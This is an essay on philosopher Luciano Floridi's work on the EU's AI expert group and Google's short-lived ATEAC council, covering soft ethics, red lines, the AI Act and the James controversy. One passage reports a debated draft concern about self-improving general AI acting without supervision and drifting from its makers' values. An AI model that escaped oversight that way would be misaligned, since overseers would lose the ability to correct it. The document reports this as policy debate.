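# Luciano Floridi on the EU's AI expert group and Google's ethics council

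## Floridi and the idea of advising companies and governments on AI ethics

Luciano Floridi is an Italian and British philosopher who in spring 2019 sat on two advisory bodies on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). The first was the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (the expert group). The Commission appointed its 52 members in June 2018. The second was Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), a panel of eight outsiders. Google announced the council on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it on 4 April, before it had met.

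The Commission is the European Union's executive and drafts its laws. In April 2021 it proposed the AI Act, which the Union adopted in 2024 and which applies to companies offering AI systems in Europe, including Google. For nine days, Floridi was therefore advising both a future regulator and a company it would regulate. The two appointments are worth discussing together because they raise the questions of whether one person can usefully do both and whether such bodies achieve much at all. Floridi came to both roles with a theory of what ethical advice is for and some experience of giving it to Google.

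Floridi was born in Rome in 1964. He took his doctorate at Warwick, working on epistemology and the philosophy of logic, and later turned to what he calls the philosophy of information. In his view, as described in the Pacific Standard profile *Google's Philosopher*, everything that exists, including people, countries and billboards, consists fundamentally of information, and someone's personal information is as much a part of them as their left arm. Identity theft is therefore closer to kidnapping than to stealing. He also helped to establish information ethics, which studies the moral problems raised by data, algorithms and the practices around them. In 2018 and 2019 he was Professor of Philosophy and Ethics of Information at Oxford, working at the Oxford Internet Institute. He moved to Yale in 2023 as founding director of its Digital Ethics Center, and he also holds a chair at Bologna,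 according to *Luciano Floridi*, an interview by ISSNAF, a foundation for Italian scholars in North America.

By 2018 Floridi was an experienced adviser. Two years earlier he had co-chaired work on a data science framework for the British Cabinet Office and joined the ethics advisory group of the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's independent data protection authority. The Oxford Internet Institute reported that in the year he was appointed to the expert group, he also became chair of the scientific committee of AI4People, a European forum on the social effects of AI, and of the advisory board to a new parliamentary commission on technology ethics in Britain. In *Digital Ethics, Facebook, and Bentham's Panopticon* (2016), an interview for the American Philosophical Association's blog, he argued that philosophers should take on such work because they are good at what he calls conceptual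 design, and because obscurantism and fundamentalism will fill the gap if they stay away. He also warned them against getting too involved with the real world, since their job is to shape ideas that others can use.

### Advising and deciding

An advisory body makes recommendations, but someone else decides. Google must comply with or appeal an order from a European court or data protection authority to remove a link, but if a panel of advisers recommends removing it, Google may follow all, part or none of the advice. Nobody can sue the company for ignoring its panel. Advisers get their influence from the recipient's wish to hear them and from the embarrassment of being seen to ignore advice that the public can read.

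Governments and companies both appoint panels to advise them on AI ethics. The European Commission chose its expert group from academia, civil society and industry through an open selection process, and asked it for recommendations on future AI policy and on the ethical and legal issues. Such advice can end up in a bill, which legislators amend and pass into law, and courts then enforce that law against everyone. A company's council advises management on the company's own conduct. Management can act on the advice much sooner, because no parliament has to vote on it, and can drop it just as quickly.

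A company also has more freedom in how it runs the process. In *The right to be forgotten roadshow and the power of Google* (2014), Paul Bernal, a lecturer in law at the University of East Anglia, made this point about the first Google council on which Floridi sat. He observed that Google controlled, directly or indirectly, where the council went, who gave evidence and what was on the agenda. He found nothing wrong with that, but he wanted people to recognise that the council was "taking soundings on Google's terms".

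### Soft and hard ethics

Floridi's case for advising companies rests on a distinction between two kinds of ethics, which differ in their relation to the law. He set it out in *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (Floridi, 2018), a paper from research that Google funded. Hard ethics is the moral reasoning that goes into making, changing or resisting law. It can require what the law forbids, and his example is Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Soft ethics, which he also calls "post-compliance" ethics, takes existing law as given and concerns what one ought to do beyond it. In soft ethics "ought" implies "may", meaning that it requires only what the law already permits. Both kinds keep the older rule that "ought" implies "can", so neither requires the impossible.

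In a later article, *The End of an Era*, Floridi (2021) gives the simplest example of soft ethics, an employer who pays staff more than the law requires. The employer has met the legal minimum but can still ask whether to pay more. The 2018 paper also has a case about pay, but it illustrates hard ethics. Iceland passed a law obliging employers to prove that they pay men and women equally, and the moral case for passing it was hard ethics because it aimed to create a new legal duty. Once such a law is in force, obeying it is mere compliance, and soft ethics concerns what employers should do beyond the new minimum.

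Floridi argues that a company has reasons to do more than obey the law. He compares regulation to the rules of a game, which separate legal moves from illegal ones but do not show how to play well. He also argues that ethical analysis serves the company's own interest through what he calls a "dual advantage". It can help the company find uses of technology that the public would welcome and avoid costly mistakes. His example of such a mistake is the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

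Floridi considered soft ethics appropriate only where the law is already morally decent and respects human rights. He thought it a mistake to rely on it in China, North Korea or Russia, and thought the EU the best place for it. His example was the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has 99 articles that a company must obey before it can claim to go further. The idea fitted AI less well in 2018, because there was no comparable law on AI and a company could be "post-compliance" after meeting few legal requirements. Floridi did allow for soft ethics where regulations "provide no guidance". He also concluded from a House of Lords report on AI that fostering an ethical approach within current legislation may be preferable to promoting new laws, an argument that a company hoping to avoid new laws could also make.

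Under this scheme, Floridi's two roles in 2019 involved different kinds of work. Advising the Commission on future legislation is hard ethics, while advising Google on how to behave within existing law is soft ethics. Floridi held that the two complement each other and are often impossible to separate in practice, so doing both was not inconsistent. But the distinction doesn't settle whether someone who helps shape the rules should also advise a firm that must follow them.

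Self-regulation, in which an industry writes and enforces its own rules without legal compulsion, turns soft ethics into policy. Floridi recalled meetings in Brussels, in the years after 2004, at which managers, legislators and civil servants all supported it, as he often did himself. Companies can write and revise a code faster than a parliament can pass a law, which matters in an industry that changes quickly. A good code might prevent disasters in the meantime and prepare firms for future laws, and legislators could adopt what worked. He wanted self-regulation to complement legislation, as a first step "to be followed by many others", including legal ones.

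Floridi did not accept every form of self-regulation that companies proposed. When Facebook proposed to keep under-13s off its platform through a code of conduct, he objected that giving parents the means to check on their children does not shift legal responsibility from the company to the parents. A shop that sells alcohol to a child is liable whatever the parents did. His model was Olivetti, whose head, Adriano Olivetti, built a factory and housing at Ivrea in Piedmont based on communitarian ideals. If firms could behave like that by choice, it was reasonable for a philosopher to help them work out how. In 2014, when Google first asked for his help, Floridi thought self-regulation was a realistic hope, but by late 2021 he had concluded that it had failed.

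### Google's 2014 council on the right to be forgotten

That first request followed a court ruling. In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed, as the law required, a notice about a repossessed property that Mario Costeja González co-owned. Years later a Google search on his name still brought it up. Spain's data protection authority let the newspaper keep the notice but told Google to remove the links. Google appealed, and the Spanish court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for guidance. On 13 May 2014, against the advice of its Advocate General, the Court held that a search engine is responsible for the personal information it processes. It must therefore consider requests to remove links from searches on a person's name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant, no longer relevant or excessive, unless the public has an interest in finding it. Because the original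 page stays online, Floridi argued in his 2015 essay *The Right to Be Forgotten* that the so-called right was at most a "right to be delinked".

The ruling left Google to judge each request first. Google received more than 12,000 within a day of putting up an online form, according to Van Alsenoy and Ausloos, two researchers at the University of Leuven. In July 2014 the company announced a council to advise it. Floridi was one of ten members, two of whom were Google executives, chairman Eric Schmidt and chief legal officer David Drummond. The eight outsiders included Jimmy Wales, a founder of Wikipedia, Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, a former German justice minister, and Floridi, the only philosopher. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Luciano Floridi Appointed to Google's Advisory Council* (2014) quoted him as saying that European data protection law was outdated and that the situation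 called for "new and bold ideas". The outsiders said they took expenses but no pay and had signed no contract or non-disclosure agreement with Google, according to The Next Web's *Google's advisory committee says no to global right to be forgotten* (2015).

Between September and November the council held seven public meetings, in Madrid, Rome, Paris, Warsaw, Berlin, London and Brussels. Floridi often pressed speakers to go beyond their prepared remarks. According to Van Alsenoy and Ausloos, the useful discussion was about whether Google should consult publishers before removing a link, whether an independent arbiter should decide instead of Google, and whether removals should apply worldwide. Several experts, though, spent most of their time attacking the Court's ruling when the council had asked for help in applying it. Critics called the tour a PR stunt or thinly disguised lobbying. The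 last session, in Brussels, disappointed Floridi. In a *Guardian* article that survives as Manchester Digital's *Right to be forgotten poses more questions than answers*, he wrote that no new ideas had emerged there and that the council had perhaps missed a chance to take intellectual risks.

The council's 44-page report came out in February 2015. It gave Google four criteria for judging a request: the person's role in public life, the type of information, its source and its age. It also advised Google to notify publishers of removals as far as the law allowed and to give them a way to challenge those decisions. In his review, *Final Report by Advisory Council to Google on "Right to be Forgotten"*, the German lawyer Härting (2015) found every criterion convincing but found no ranking among them. Public health weighed strongly against removing a link and falsehood weighed strongly in favour,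 so the criteria did not settle what Google should do about a false article on public health.

The majority supported Google's existing practice of removing links from all the European versions of its search engine but not from google.com. The previous November, however, the EU's national data protection regulators had asked for removal on every relevant domain, including ".com".

Five of the eight outsiders added dissenting opinions, which conflicted with one another. Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger sided with the regulators and wanted links removed worldwide. Wales opposed any law that made a commercial company the judge of expression and privacy, and he called the recommendations deeply flawed because the law behind them was. Floridi had asked everyone not to add a dissent. In *Should You Have The Right To Be Forgotten On Google?*, Floridi (2015) explained that the text was a finely balanced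 compromise and that he had conceded two points himself. He had wanted publishers to have a firm right to know about each request and to appeal. He had also wanted links removed only from the search engine of the person's own country, because over 95 per cent of European searches took place on local versions and a worldwide rule would impose a European ruling on, say, Brazilians. On this second point, which divided the council from the regulators, Floridi was further from the regulators than Google was.

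Before the report appeared, Bernal had suspected that Google would appoint only people to the council who leaned its way or seemed "malleable". Five of the eight members dissented, which is hard to reconcile with that suspicion, and Floridi supported his position on territory with arguments that don't depend on Google's interests. Bernal's complaint about control of the process holds up better. *Google's lip service to privacy*, published in The Conversation, pointed out that the report did not examine how Google had handled any of the tens of thousands of requests it had already processed, although Floridi and the Cambridge researcher Julia Powles had recommended doing so. The council could therefore propose criteria but could not tell the public how well Google was applying its existing ones.

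Floridi's own assessment was modestly favourable. He described the territorial compromise as "better than nothing", and in 2021 he credited the council with some success and called it the first of many similar initiatives, which later included ATEAC. He was less sure about its effect on Google. The report had no legal standing, and Google did not have to account to its advisers for how it used the report. When the APA interviewed him in 2016, a year after publication, Floridi could say only that Google had taken the guidelines on board "as far as I know".

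## The European Commission's expert group: members, disputes and results

The Commission gave its expert group a much wider task than Google had given its council in 2014. It published an open call for members in March 2018 and asked the 52 people it chose to write two reports. The first would give ethical guidelines to people who develop and use AI, and the second would make recommendations to the EU and its member states on investment and regulation. Smuha (2019), the lawyer who coordinated the group, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that it was one of around 700 advising the Commission.

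Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive who sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP, chaired the group. It had six months from its first meeting to produce draft guidelines and three more to finish them, which many members thought too short. Its rules called for consensus, with a vote only if consensus failed, and any member could refuse to sign and write a dissent. No member did so, unlike on Google's 2014 council. The 52 members agreed to the document as a whole but, according to a note on its first page, did not all agree with every statement in it.

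The group presented the Guidelines on 8 April 2019, four days after Google dissolved ATEAC, and its Policy and Investment Recommendations on 26 June. Organisations then tested the Guidelines' closing checklist until December. In July 2020 the group published a revised checklist, described on the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page, and a final paper on how its recommendations applied to particular sectors.

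### Who the members were

Two published counts of the membership give different totals. In *No red lines*, an article published in English by the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies. Including lobbying associations, industry held 26 of the 52 seats, or half. They also counted four ethicists and ten consumer and civil rights organisations. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) counted 56 members: 26 from business, 21 academics, three public agencies and six civil society organisations.

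The two counts therefore agree on the number from business. They differ on civil society partly because they sort members differently. Slides that one member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, showed at the European Parliament in March 2019 divide the 52 members into 23 from companies, 19 from academia and ten from civil society. The slides have no separate category for lobbying associations or public agencies, so some of these were probably counted as civil society. Without them, the civil society figure would be close to EUobserver's six. EUobserver did not explain its total of 56. It may have counted replacements as well as original members, but this is a guess.

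Smuha defended the selection, saying that the call had set out criteria, including a balance of gender, age and geography, and that the members came from 28 countries. She argued that industry belonged in the group because companies would have to apply the guidelines, and that the consensus rule prevented any one camp from imposing its views. But Thiébaut Weber, who represented the European Trade Union Confederation, told EUobserver that the members did not know what criteria the Commission had used to choose them. His confederation joined the group only when one of its own member unions gave up a place. EUobserver also reported, from internal documents, that the Commission had first planned for more civil society experts and fewer from companies.

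Other members refused when Google's representative, Jakob Uszkoreit, proposed copying part of Google's own ethics guidelines into the text. But the group decided by consensus, which also gave a veto to any member it could not risk losing, and half the members came from industry.

### AI4People and the Guidelines' principles

Floridi's clearest influence on the group came from work he had done outside it. In 2018 the scientific committee of AI4People, which he chaired, published *An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society*, a paper with 13 authors. The paper collected dozens of principles from existing declarations on AI, found that most fitted under four headings long familiar from medical ethics, and added a fifth, explicability.

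The High-Level Expert Group on AI adopted all five principles in its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which it published for consultation on 18 December 2018. By April 2019 it had cut them to four and renamed most of them.

| AI4People and the December 2018 draft | The Guidelines, April 2019 |
|---|---|
| Beneficence ("do good") | No separate principle |
| Non-maleficence ("do no harm") | Prevention of harm |
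| Autonomy | Respect for human autonomy |
| Justice | Fairness |
| Explicability | Explicability |

Explicability covers whether people can understand how a system works and whether someone is accountable for it. If a bank's software refuses a loan, for example, the applicant should be able to learn why and who is responsible for the decision. The group credited the term to the AI4People paper in its draft. Metzinger thought the final text glossed over the difficulty of explaining such systems by talking about traceability and audits. Another member, Sabine Köszegi of the Technical University of Vienna, told Klöver and Fanta that the work had shown above all how much research the problem still needed.

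Four of the paper's authors sat on the expert group: Floridi, the computer scientist Virginia Dignum, the roboticist Raja Chatila and Francesca Rossi of IBM. Shared authorship shows only that they had an opportunity to promote the framework. The draft provides better evidence of its influence, since the group wrote there that AI4People had "proposed and justified" its five principles. In a letter defending the AI Act during the final negotiations, Floridi and Baracchi (2023) wrote that the framework had guided the group's "initial work", and the draft supports this.

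AI4People goes further on its website, claiming that the expert group adopted its framework and that the framework underpins the process that led to the AI Act. This is too strong, because the group dropped beneficence after what Smuha described as one of its most controversial discussions, and it also used other sources. The first of these was a statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, a standing body that advises the Commission. AI4People had also drawn on that statement, so some of what the Guidelines and the framework share may have come from it. The University of Oxford submitted *Defining A New Ethics for the Digital Age* to a national research assessment as evidence of Floridi's influence. The evidence it listed from the Guidelines was the references to him on two pages.

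The principles take up only the first of the Guidelines' three chapters. In the second, the group derived seven requirements from them:

- human agency and oversight, so that people can make informed decisions and intervene in what a system does
- technical robustness and safety, including a fallback plan for when something goes wrong
- privacy and data governance, which covers the quality of data and who may have access to it
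- transparency, including telling people that they are dealing with an AI system
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability, including audits and a way for people to obtain redress

The third chapter turns each requirement into questions for a developer to answer. Smuha saw this practical material as the group's main advance on earlier lists of principles. Nothing in the record connects it to Floridi in particular.

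The consultation drew more than 500 comments. Some readers thought the draft blurred the line between ethics and law, and suspected "ethics washing", the use of ethical debate to put off regulation. A small legal task force then reviewed the text. In the final version, AI must be lawful, ethical and robust to count as trustworthy, and the group stated that the Guidelines were not a substitute for present or future law. The Guidelines were still voluntary, which some critics objected to. Smuha replied that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and had separately asked the same group for advice on regulation.

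Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, who was jointly responsible for drafting that advice, told Klöver and Fanta that the group had suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared finishing the Guidelines late. The Recommendations nevertheless appeared less than three months after the Guidelines. The group recommended that the Commission consider compulsory traceability, audits and advance checks for systems with a significant effect on people's lives. Pachl later called the part on regulation "rather watered-down".

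### The red lines

The group had originally asked Metzinger, who taught at Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define red lines, meaning uses of AI that Europe would rule out whatever their benefits. After several workshops they had a list that, according to Klöver and Fanta, included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens as practised in China, automated identification by facial recognition, and covert AI systems, which hide that they are machines.

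Ala-Pietilä then told Metzinger to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses, EUobserver reported. Metzinger recalled that industry representatives threatened to leave if the word stayed in the document. Pachl said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby DigitalEurope, had made sure that the term "red lines" was removed. These accounts come from the side that lost, and Smuha mentions no ultimatum. But Metzinger and Pachl represented different interests, and they agree that industry opposed this language. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta.

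Much of the softening had already happened by the December draft, which listed the four uses under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI" and noted that members could not agree how far each was a concern. The group supported the European Parliament's call for a common, legally binding position on autonomous weapons but added that such weapons could also reduce collateral damage. On scoring, it objected mainly to schemes that were disproportionate or had no declared purpose. The draft's section on citizens' rights still included an outright prohibition, stating that citizens "should never be subject to systematic scoring by government", but the final Guidelines omit that sentence.

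Metzinger's complaint that the finished document contained no non-negotiable principles is not quite right. In a new passage on trade-offs, the group wrote that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and that nobody may balance them against other goods. It also wrote that if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system should not go ahead in that form, which Metzinger acknowledged in his slides. However, the Guidelines do not list the uses that fail this test. A company planning to score citizens would have to decide for itself whether its scheme violated human dignity, whereas a red line would have settled the matter in advance.

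The expert group restored one red line within three months. In its Recommendations of June 2019, it called for a ban on AI-enabled mass scoring of individuals.

### The dispute over long-term risks

Metzinger also wanted the Guidelines to address dangers from AI systems much more capable than those of 2018. The draft had a section on these dangers, which the group introduced as "highly controversial". It named three examples: artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents that make and act on their own moral judgements, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. The section argued that even a very unlikely event deserves attention if it would do enough harm. Long footnotes added that conscious machines might suffer, and that a system that kept redesigning itself might lose the values its makers had given it.

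Floridi firmly opposed this section. Klöver and Fanta reported that he and Dignum had threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in the document, but they named no source and quoted neither of them. Floridi (2021), in *The European Legislation on AI*, confirmed the objection but did not mention a threat. He wrote that he was among those who "strongly insisted" on removing what he considered unscientific statements about "fanciful things" such as artificial consciousness. In his view, scaremongering had irresponsibly distracted the public, the European Parliament and, at first, the expert group.

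This dispute did not set industry against everyone else. Metzinger and Floridi were both philosophers, and Smuha noted that divisions on general AI often did not follow members' backgrounds. Most members accepted that long-term risks deserved study, but they argued until the last hour of the last meeting about whether these particular possibilities were real risks. One member, Jaan Tallinn, had co-founded a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, and two of the centre's researchers also advised the group, according to CSER's *EU ethics guidelines published*. Metzinger worked on some late passages with the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who reported in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) that their efforts had not made it into the final text.

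The official English text keeps a short passage on "potential longer-term concerns", which the group recommends assessing regularly, although Klöver and Fanta wrote that the section had "disappeared completely" except for a hint in a footnote. The examples moved from the main text to a footnote, which says that some members considered general AI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and superintelligence to be such concerns, while many others thought them unrealistic. The explanations of why each might be dangerous were removed. Floridi therefore got most of what he wanted, but the text still mentions the subject.

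### From the Guidelines to the AI Act

Metzinger published his assessment as soon as the Guidelines came out. In extracts reprinted as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called them "a compromise of which I am not proud" and also the best document in the world on the subject. He found the text lukewarm and deliberately vague, and thought the phrase "trustworthy AI" was nonsense because only people can be trustworthy. But neither the United States nor China had anything comparable, and he praised the group for basing its principles on European fundamental rights. He thought only the next Commission, due to start work after the summer, could realistically draw convincing red lines.

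Metzinger was disappointed when the new Commission, as its first step, published a White Paper on AI in February 2020 without waiting for the group's final results. He and a fellow member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, responded in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. They welcomed the proposal to check high-risk systems before sale, but complained that the Commission had mostly ignored the group's detailed proposals and had left its members to read about the White Paper in the press. They concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

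Floridi reached nearly the opposite conclusion when the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, writing that the proposal "explicitly adopts" the expert group's ethical guidelines. But he criticised it as weak on redress for people harmed by AI, which had been one of AI4People's main recommendations. He also disliked the term "human-centric", which the expert group had used, because it seemed to put humanity above the environment.

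His claim about the guidelines is only partly right. Several of their seven requirements, including human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency, have become legal duties for high-risk systems. But EUobserver found that the Commission had used only five of the seven in its proposal, explaining in a footnote that environmental and social well-being were too vague for a legal act. All seven appear in a recital of the Act that the EU adopted in 2024. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but create no duties. The Act also encourages companies to follow the guidelines through voluntary codes of conduct. Its binding rules depend mainly on how risky a use of AI is, and Mantelero (2025) considers it a weakness that the Act is not built around principles designed for AI.

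The four proposed red lines have fared differently under the Act:

- **Citizen scoring** is banned where a score based on people's behaviour or character leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. The 2021 proposal covered only public authorities, but the final ban extends to companies.
- **Facial identification** is restricted. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places except for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, and normally need prior authorisation. Searching recorded images is legal under conditions. The Act does ban building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or CCTV.
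- **Covert AI** is subject to disclosure. Providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine unless this is obvious, with an exception for some systems used against crime.
- **Autonomous weapons** are outside the Act's scope, because it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Metzinger was therefore right that red lines would have to come from the Commission, although only the ban on scoring comes close to the kind he had wanted. The expert group had asked for that ban in June 2019, but the Commission, the Parliament and the member states all shaped the law afterwards, so the timing alone does not show how much the group's request influenced it. In July 2021, three months after the Commission proposed the Act, Metzinger still criticized how Europe had gone about it but told the German magazine Forschung & Lehre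 (2021) that the basic European idea was exactly right.

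## Google's advisory council: nine days from announcement to dissolution

In June 2018, the month the Commission appointed the expert group, Google released its AI Principles, which listed AI applications it would not build. It was under pressure from its staff over Project Maven, a programme in which it was developing AI for the US military to analyse drone footage. In April thousands of employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and dozens resigned in May, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google said it would not renew the contract, and released the principles on 7 June.

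Google set itself seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people. Under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", it then listed four kinds of technology:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance tools that break international norms
- anything built for a purpose that conflicts with established principles of human rights or international law

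Under the first item, Google could proceed wherever it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, so it was not really a red line. The item on surveillance depended on norms that Google did not name. The one on weapons was firmer, although Google added that it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

By December 2018, Google had set up three internal bodies to apply these principles to its products. A "responsible innovation" team made first assessments, a group of senior experts from across the company advised, and a council of senior executives made the hardest decisions. Together they had carried out more than 100 reviews. Most of the projects already fitted the principles, but reviewers modified some and held back a few, including a general-purpose facial recognition service that other companies could have built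 into their own products. Google also said it would add an external advisory group.

### The members and their task

Google announced the group, ATEAC, on 26 March 2019. Kent Walker, its head of global affairs, presented it at a conference in San Francisco and in a blog post, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). The eight members, whose careers Google (2019) described in a longer set of biographies, were:

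- **Alessandro Acquisti**, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies privacy
- **Bubacarr Bah**, a mathematician at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in South Africa
- **Joanna Bryson**, a researcher in psychology and AI at the University of Bath, who had worked on AI ethics on and off since 1996
- **William Burns**, a former US deputy secretary of state who later became head of the CIA
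- **De Kai**, a computer scientist in Hong Kong and a pioneer of machine translation
- **Luciano Floridi**, again the only philosopher
- **Dyan Gibbens**, a former US Air Force engineer who ran Trumbull, a company making automated systems for the energy and defence industries
- **Kay Coles James**, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, who had served under both Presidents Bush

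The members were to meet four times in 2019, starting in April, to discuss difficult cases under the Principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google planned to publish a report summarising the discussions, due at the end of the year according to NDTV's *Google launches global council to advise on AI and tech ethics*. Walker told the conference he wanted to see what agenda the members would set.

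Walker did not say how Google had chosen the members, what powers they had, or whether Google would have to respond to their advice. The Commission had at least published an open call with criteria for its expert group. The planned report, a summary that Google would publish, was also a step back from the February 2015 report by Google's council on the right to be forgotten, which contained the members' own recommendations and dissents.

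After the council ended, Bryson (2019) wrote in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* that Google had wanted the members to "stress test" policies it had drafted internally. They would have spent their entire first meeting, at least a quarter of the time Google expected from them, on a facial recognition policy. Bryson wanted to ask whether the policy covered other ways of learning about people from their behaviour, such as their posture, their laughter or how they use a pen on a tablet.

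She also reported the criteria Google said it had used. It wanted people who knew things Google did not, came from a broad range of backgrounds, and would say exactly what they thought whatever the political consequences, but who were also willing to listen and change their minds. Bryson stressed that ATEAC was an advisory council on technology, although the press called it an ethics board, so not every member needed to know about ethics. Google had never meant it to have any executive control.

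### From 26 March to 4 April

Two of the members drew objections almost at once. Gibbens was a provocative choice so soon after the protests over Project Maven, since her company worked on autonomous systems for the defence industry. James attracted far more anger. The Heritage Foundation opposed regulating carbon emissions, took a hard line on immigration and argued against legal protection for LGBTQ people, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). James herself had tweeted against the Equality Act, a bill to prohibit discrimination based on sex, sexual orientation and gender identity.

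MIT Technology Review suggested that Google might have appointed James and Gibbens to appease its critics on the right. Around the time of the announcement, Pichai met President Trump, who tweeted afterwards that they had discussed "political fairness" and Google's commitment to the US military. The timing fits that explanation but does not prove it.

On 30 March Acquisti announced on Twitter that he would not take up his place on the council. He wrote that he was committed to research on fairness, rights and inclusion in AI, but did not believe the council was "the right forum" for that work.

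On 1 April, employees calling themselves Googlers Against Transphobia published an open letter demanding that Google remove James, as Kowitt (2019) reported in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with 'Anti-LGBTQ' Views Off A.I. Council*. Gizmodo reprinted the letter in full. The employees argued that the harms of AI fall mostly on people who already face discrimination, citing systems that don't recognise trans people or "see" women of colour, and AI used to profile immigrants. They thought the groups most at risk should be at the centre of decisions about AI, and that Google had instead appointed someone who opposed those groups' interests. Someone at Google had defended the choice of James as "diversity of thought", which the employees called a "weaponisation of the language of diversity".

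By that evening 855 employees had signed, along with 143 other people. The final count was 2,476 employees, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019). Common Dreams (2019) reported that more than 300 outsiders also signed. The listed signatories included Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, who said the signatories opposed "ethics-washing that makes room for bigotry".

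Google dissolved the council on 4 April. It wrote in a note added to Walker's post that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted" and that it was going "back to the drawing board". It promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions. Google did not mention James or the petition in the note, and it did not admit to any mistake.

James replied in the *Washington Post*, in an article that the Heritage Foundation republished on 11 April as *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* (James, 2019). She had taken the invitation as a sign that Google wanted to treat a wide range of views fairly, at a time when conservatives suspected it of skewing search results against them. As a black woman who had grown up fighting segregation, she found it odd to be called a bigot. In 1961, aged 12, she had been one of two dozen black children who integrated a white school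 in Richmond, where other pupils stuck her with pins and pushed her down the stairs. She thought Google had given in to a "rage mob" and denied the other members the chance to question her.

James made a fair point about that lost chance, since none of the members ever met her in the council. But she did not answer the employees' main argument, about the effects of her policy positions on trans people and immigrants. She wrote of her "unconditional acceptance of every member of the human family" without saying how it fitted with her opposition to the Equality Act. She also asked how Google could now expect conservatives to defend it against "anti-business policies from the left". This suggests that she, at least, thought her presence had some political value for Google.

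### Floridi's case for staying

Floridi did not know who the other members would be when he agreed to join, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019). He was still on the Commission's expert group at the time, and EUobserver later pointed out that Google and Microsoft funded the laboratory he ran at Oxford. After the dispute began, he explained his position in a public post.

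Floridi thought asking James for advice was a "grave error". In a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee*, he wrote that it sent the wrong message about the council's goals and that Google had misunderstood what it means to have representative views. He had personally recommended that Google remove her, and he hoped she would resign. If neither happened, he had to decide what to do. He thought the council was a good idea, and since Google had asked for his advice as well as hers, he would "double" his efforts to support knowledge and tolerance within it. Resigning might be "the only solution in the future" if he failed to make any difference, but he was not convinced he should do so "before even trying".

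Floridi and the employees agreed that Google should remove James. They disagreed about what should happen if it refused, and this depended on what harm they saw in her appointment. The employees argued that by appointing James, Google "elevates and endorses her views". If so, the appointment had already done the harm, and Floridi could not undo it by arguing in meetings. If the main danger was instead that James would influence Google's policies, it made sense for him to stay and argue against her.

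The employees directed their letter at Google and did not accuse the other members of endorsing James. Other critics did press those members to justify staying, according to an extract from Vox on Slashdot. They had reason to, because a respected philosopher makes a panel look more credible, and that credibility extends to everyone on it. Floridi had publicly condemned James's appointment, so nobody could reasonably take his presence as support for her views. But his presence still supported the council itself, including Google's right to choose its members without explaining how.

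Acquisti's withdrawal is weaker evidence against Floridi than it first appears, because Acquisti did not mention James and declined to give further reasons, so he may not have left because of her. But his decision does show that resigning early could achieve something. Two days later the employees cited it in their letter as a sign that the council was in trouble. Floridi could have added to the pressure on Google by leaving too, although he was already applying some by criticising the company publicly as a member.

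Floridi's condition for resigning later, that he had failed to make a difference, raises a more serious difficulty. To judge whether he had failed, he would have needed to know what Google did with his advice, and Google had not promised to tell him. He had already met this problem with the 2014 council, when he was unsure a year later how far Google had followed its report. He could have asked Google to commit to publishing responses as a condition of staying, but the passages of his post that the press quoted contain no such demand. Google closed the council before he could test his prediction that he could do some good there.

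### Bryson's complaint against Google

Bryson also stayed, for similar reasons. She disagreed with James but told The Register that "bullying and shunning" were not solutions and that she would have tried to persuade James in the meetings. She did not think the council was only for show. "I just don't think Google is that stupid," she told the Associated Press, as O'Brien and Lerman reported in *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*. She also defended staying on a panel with James by saying that she knew "worse about one of the other people".

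Bryson was disappointed by how Google behaved once people objected. She had expected it either to defend a difficult decision or to correct it. It could have explained why it wanted James, or removed her and kept the other members. People had told Bryson that Google would give up, and she had not believed them. On 5 April she wrote that "the people who called me naive were right". Adams reports in *Google Terminates AI Ethics Council After One Week* that she had also told the *Telegraph* that she did not understand the lack of transparency, and that there was no hope if Google could not form a policy and explain it to its own employees.

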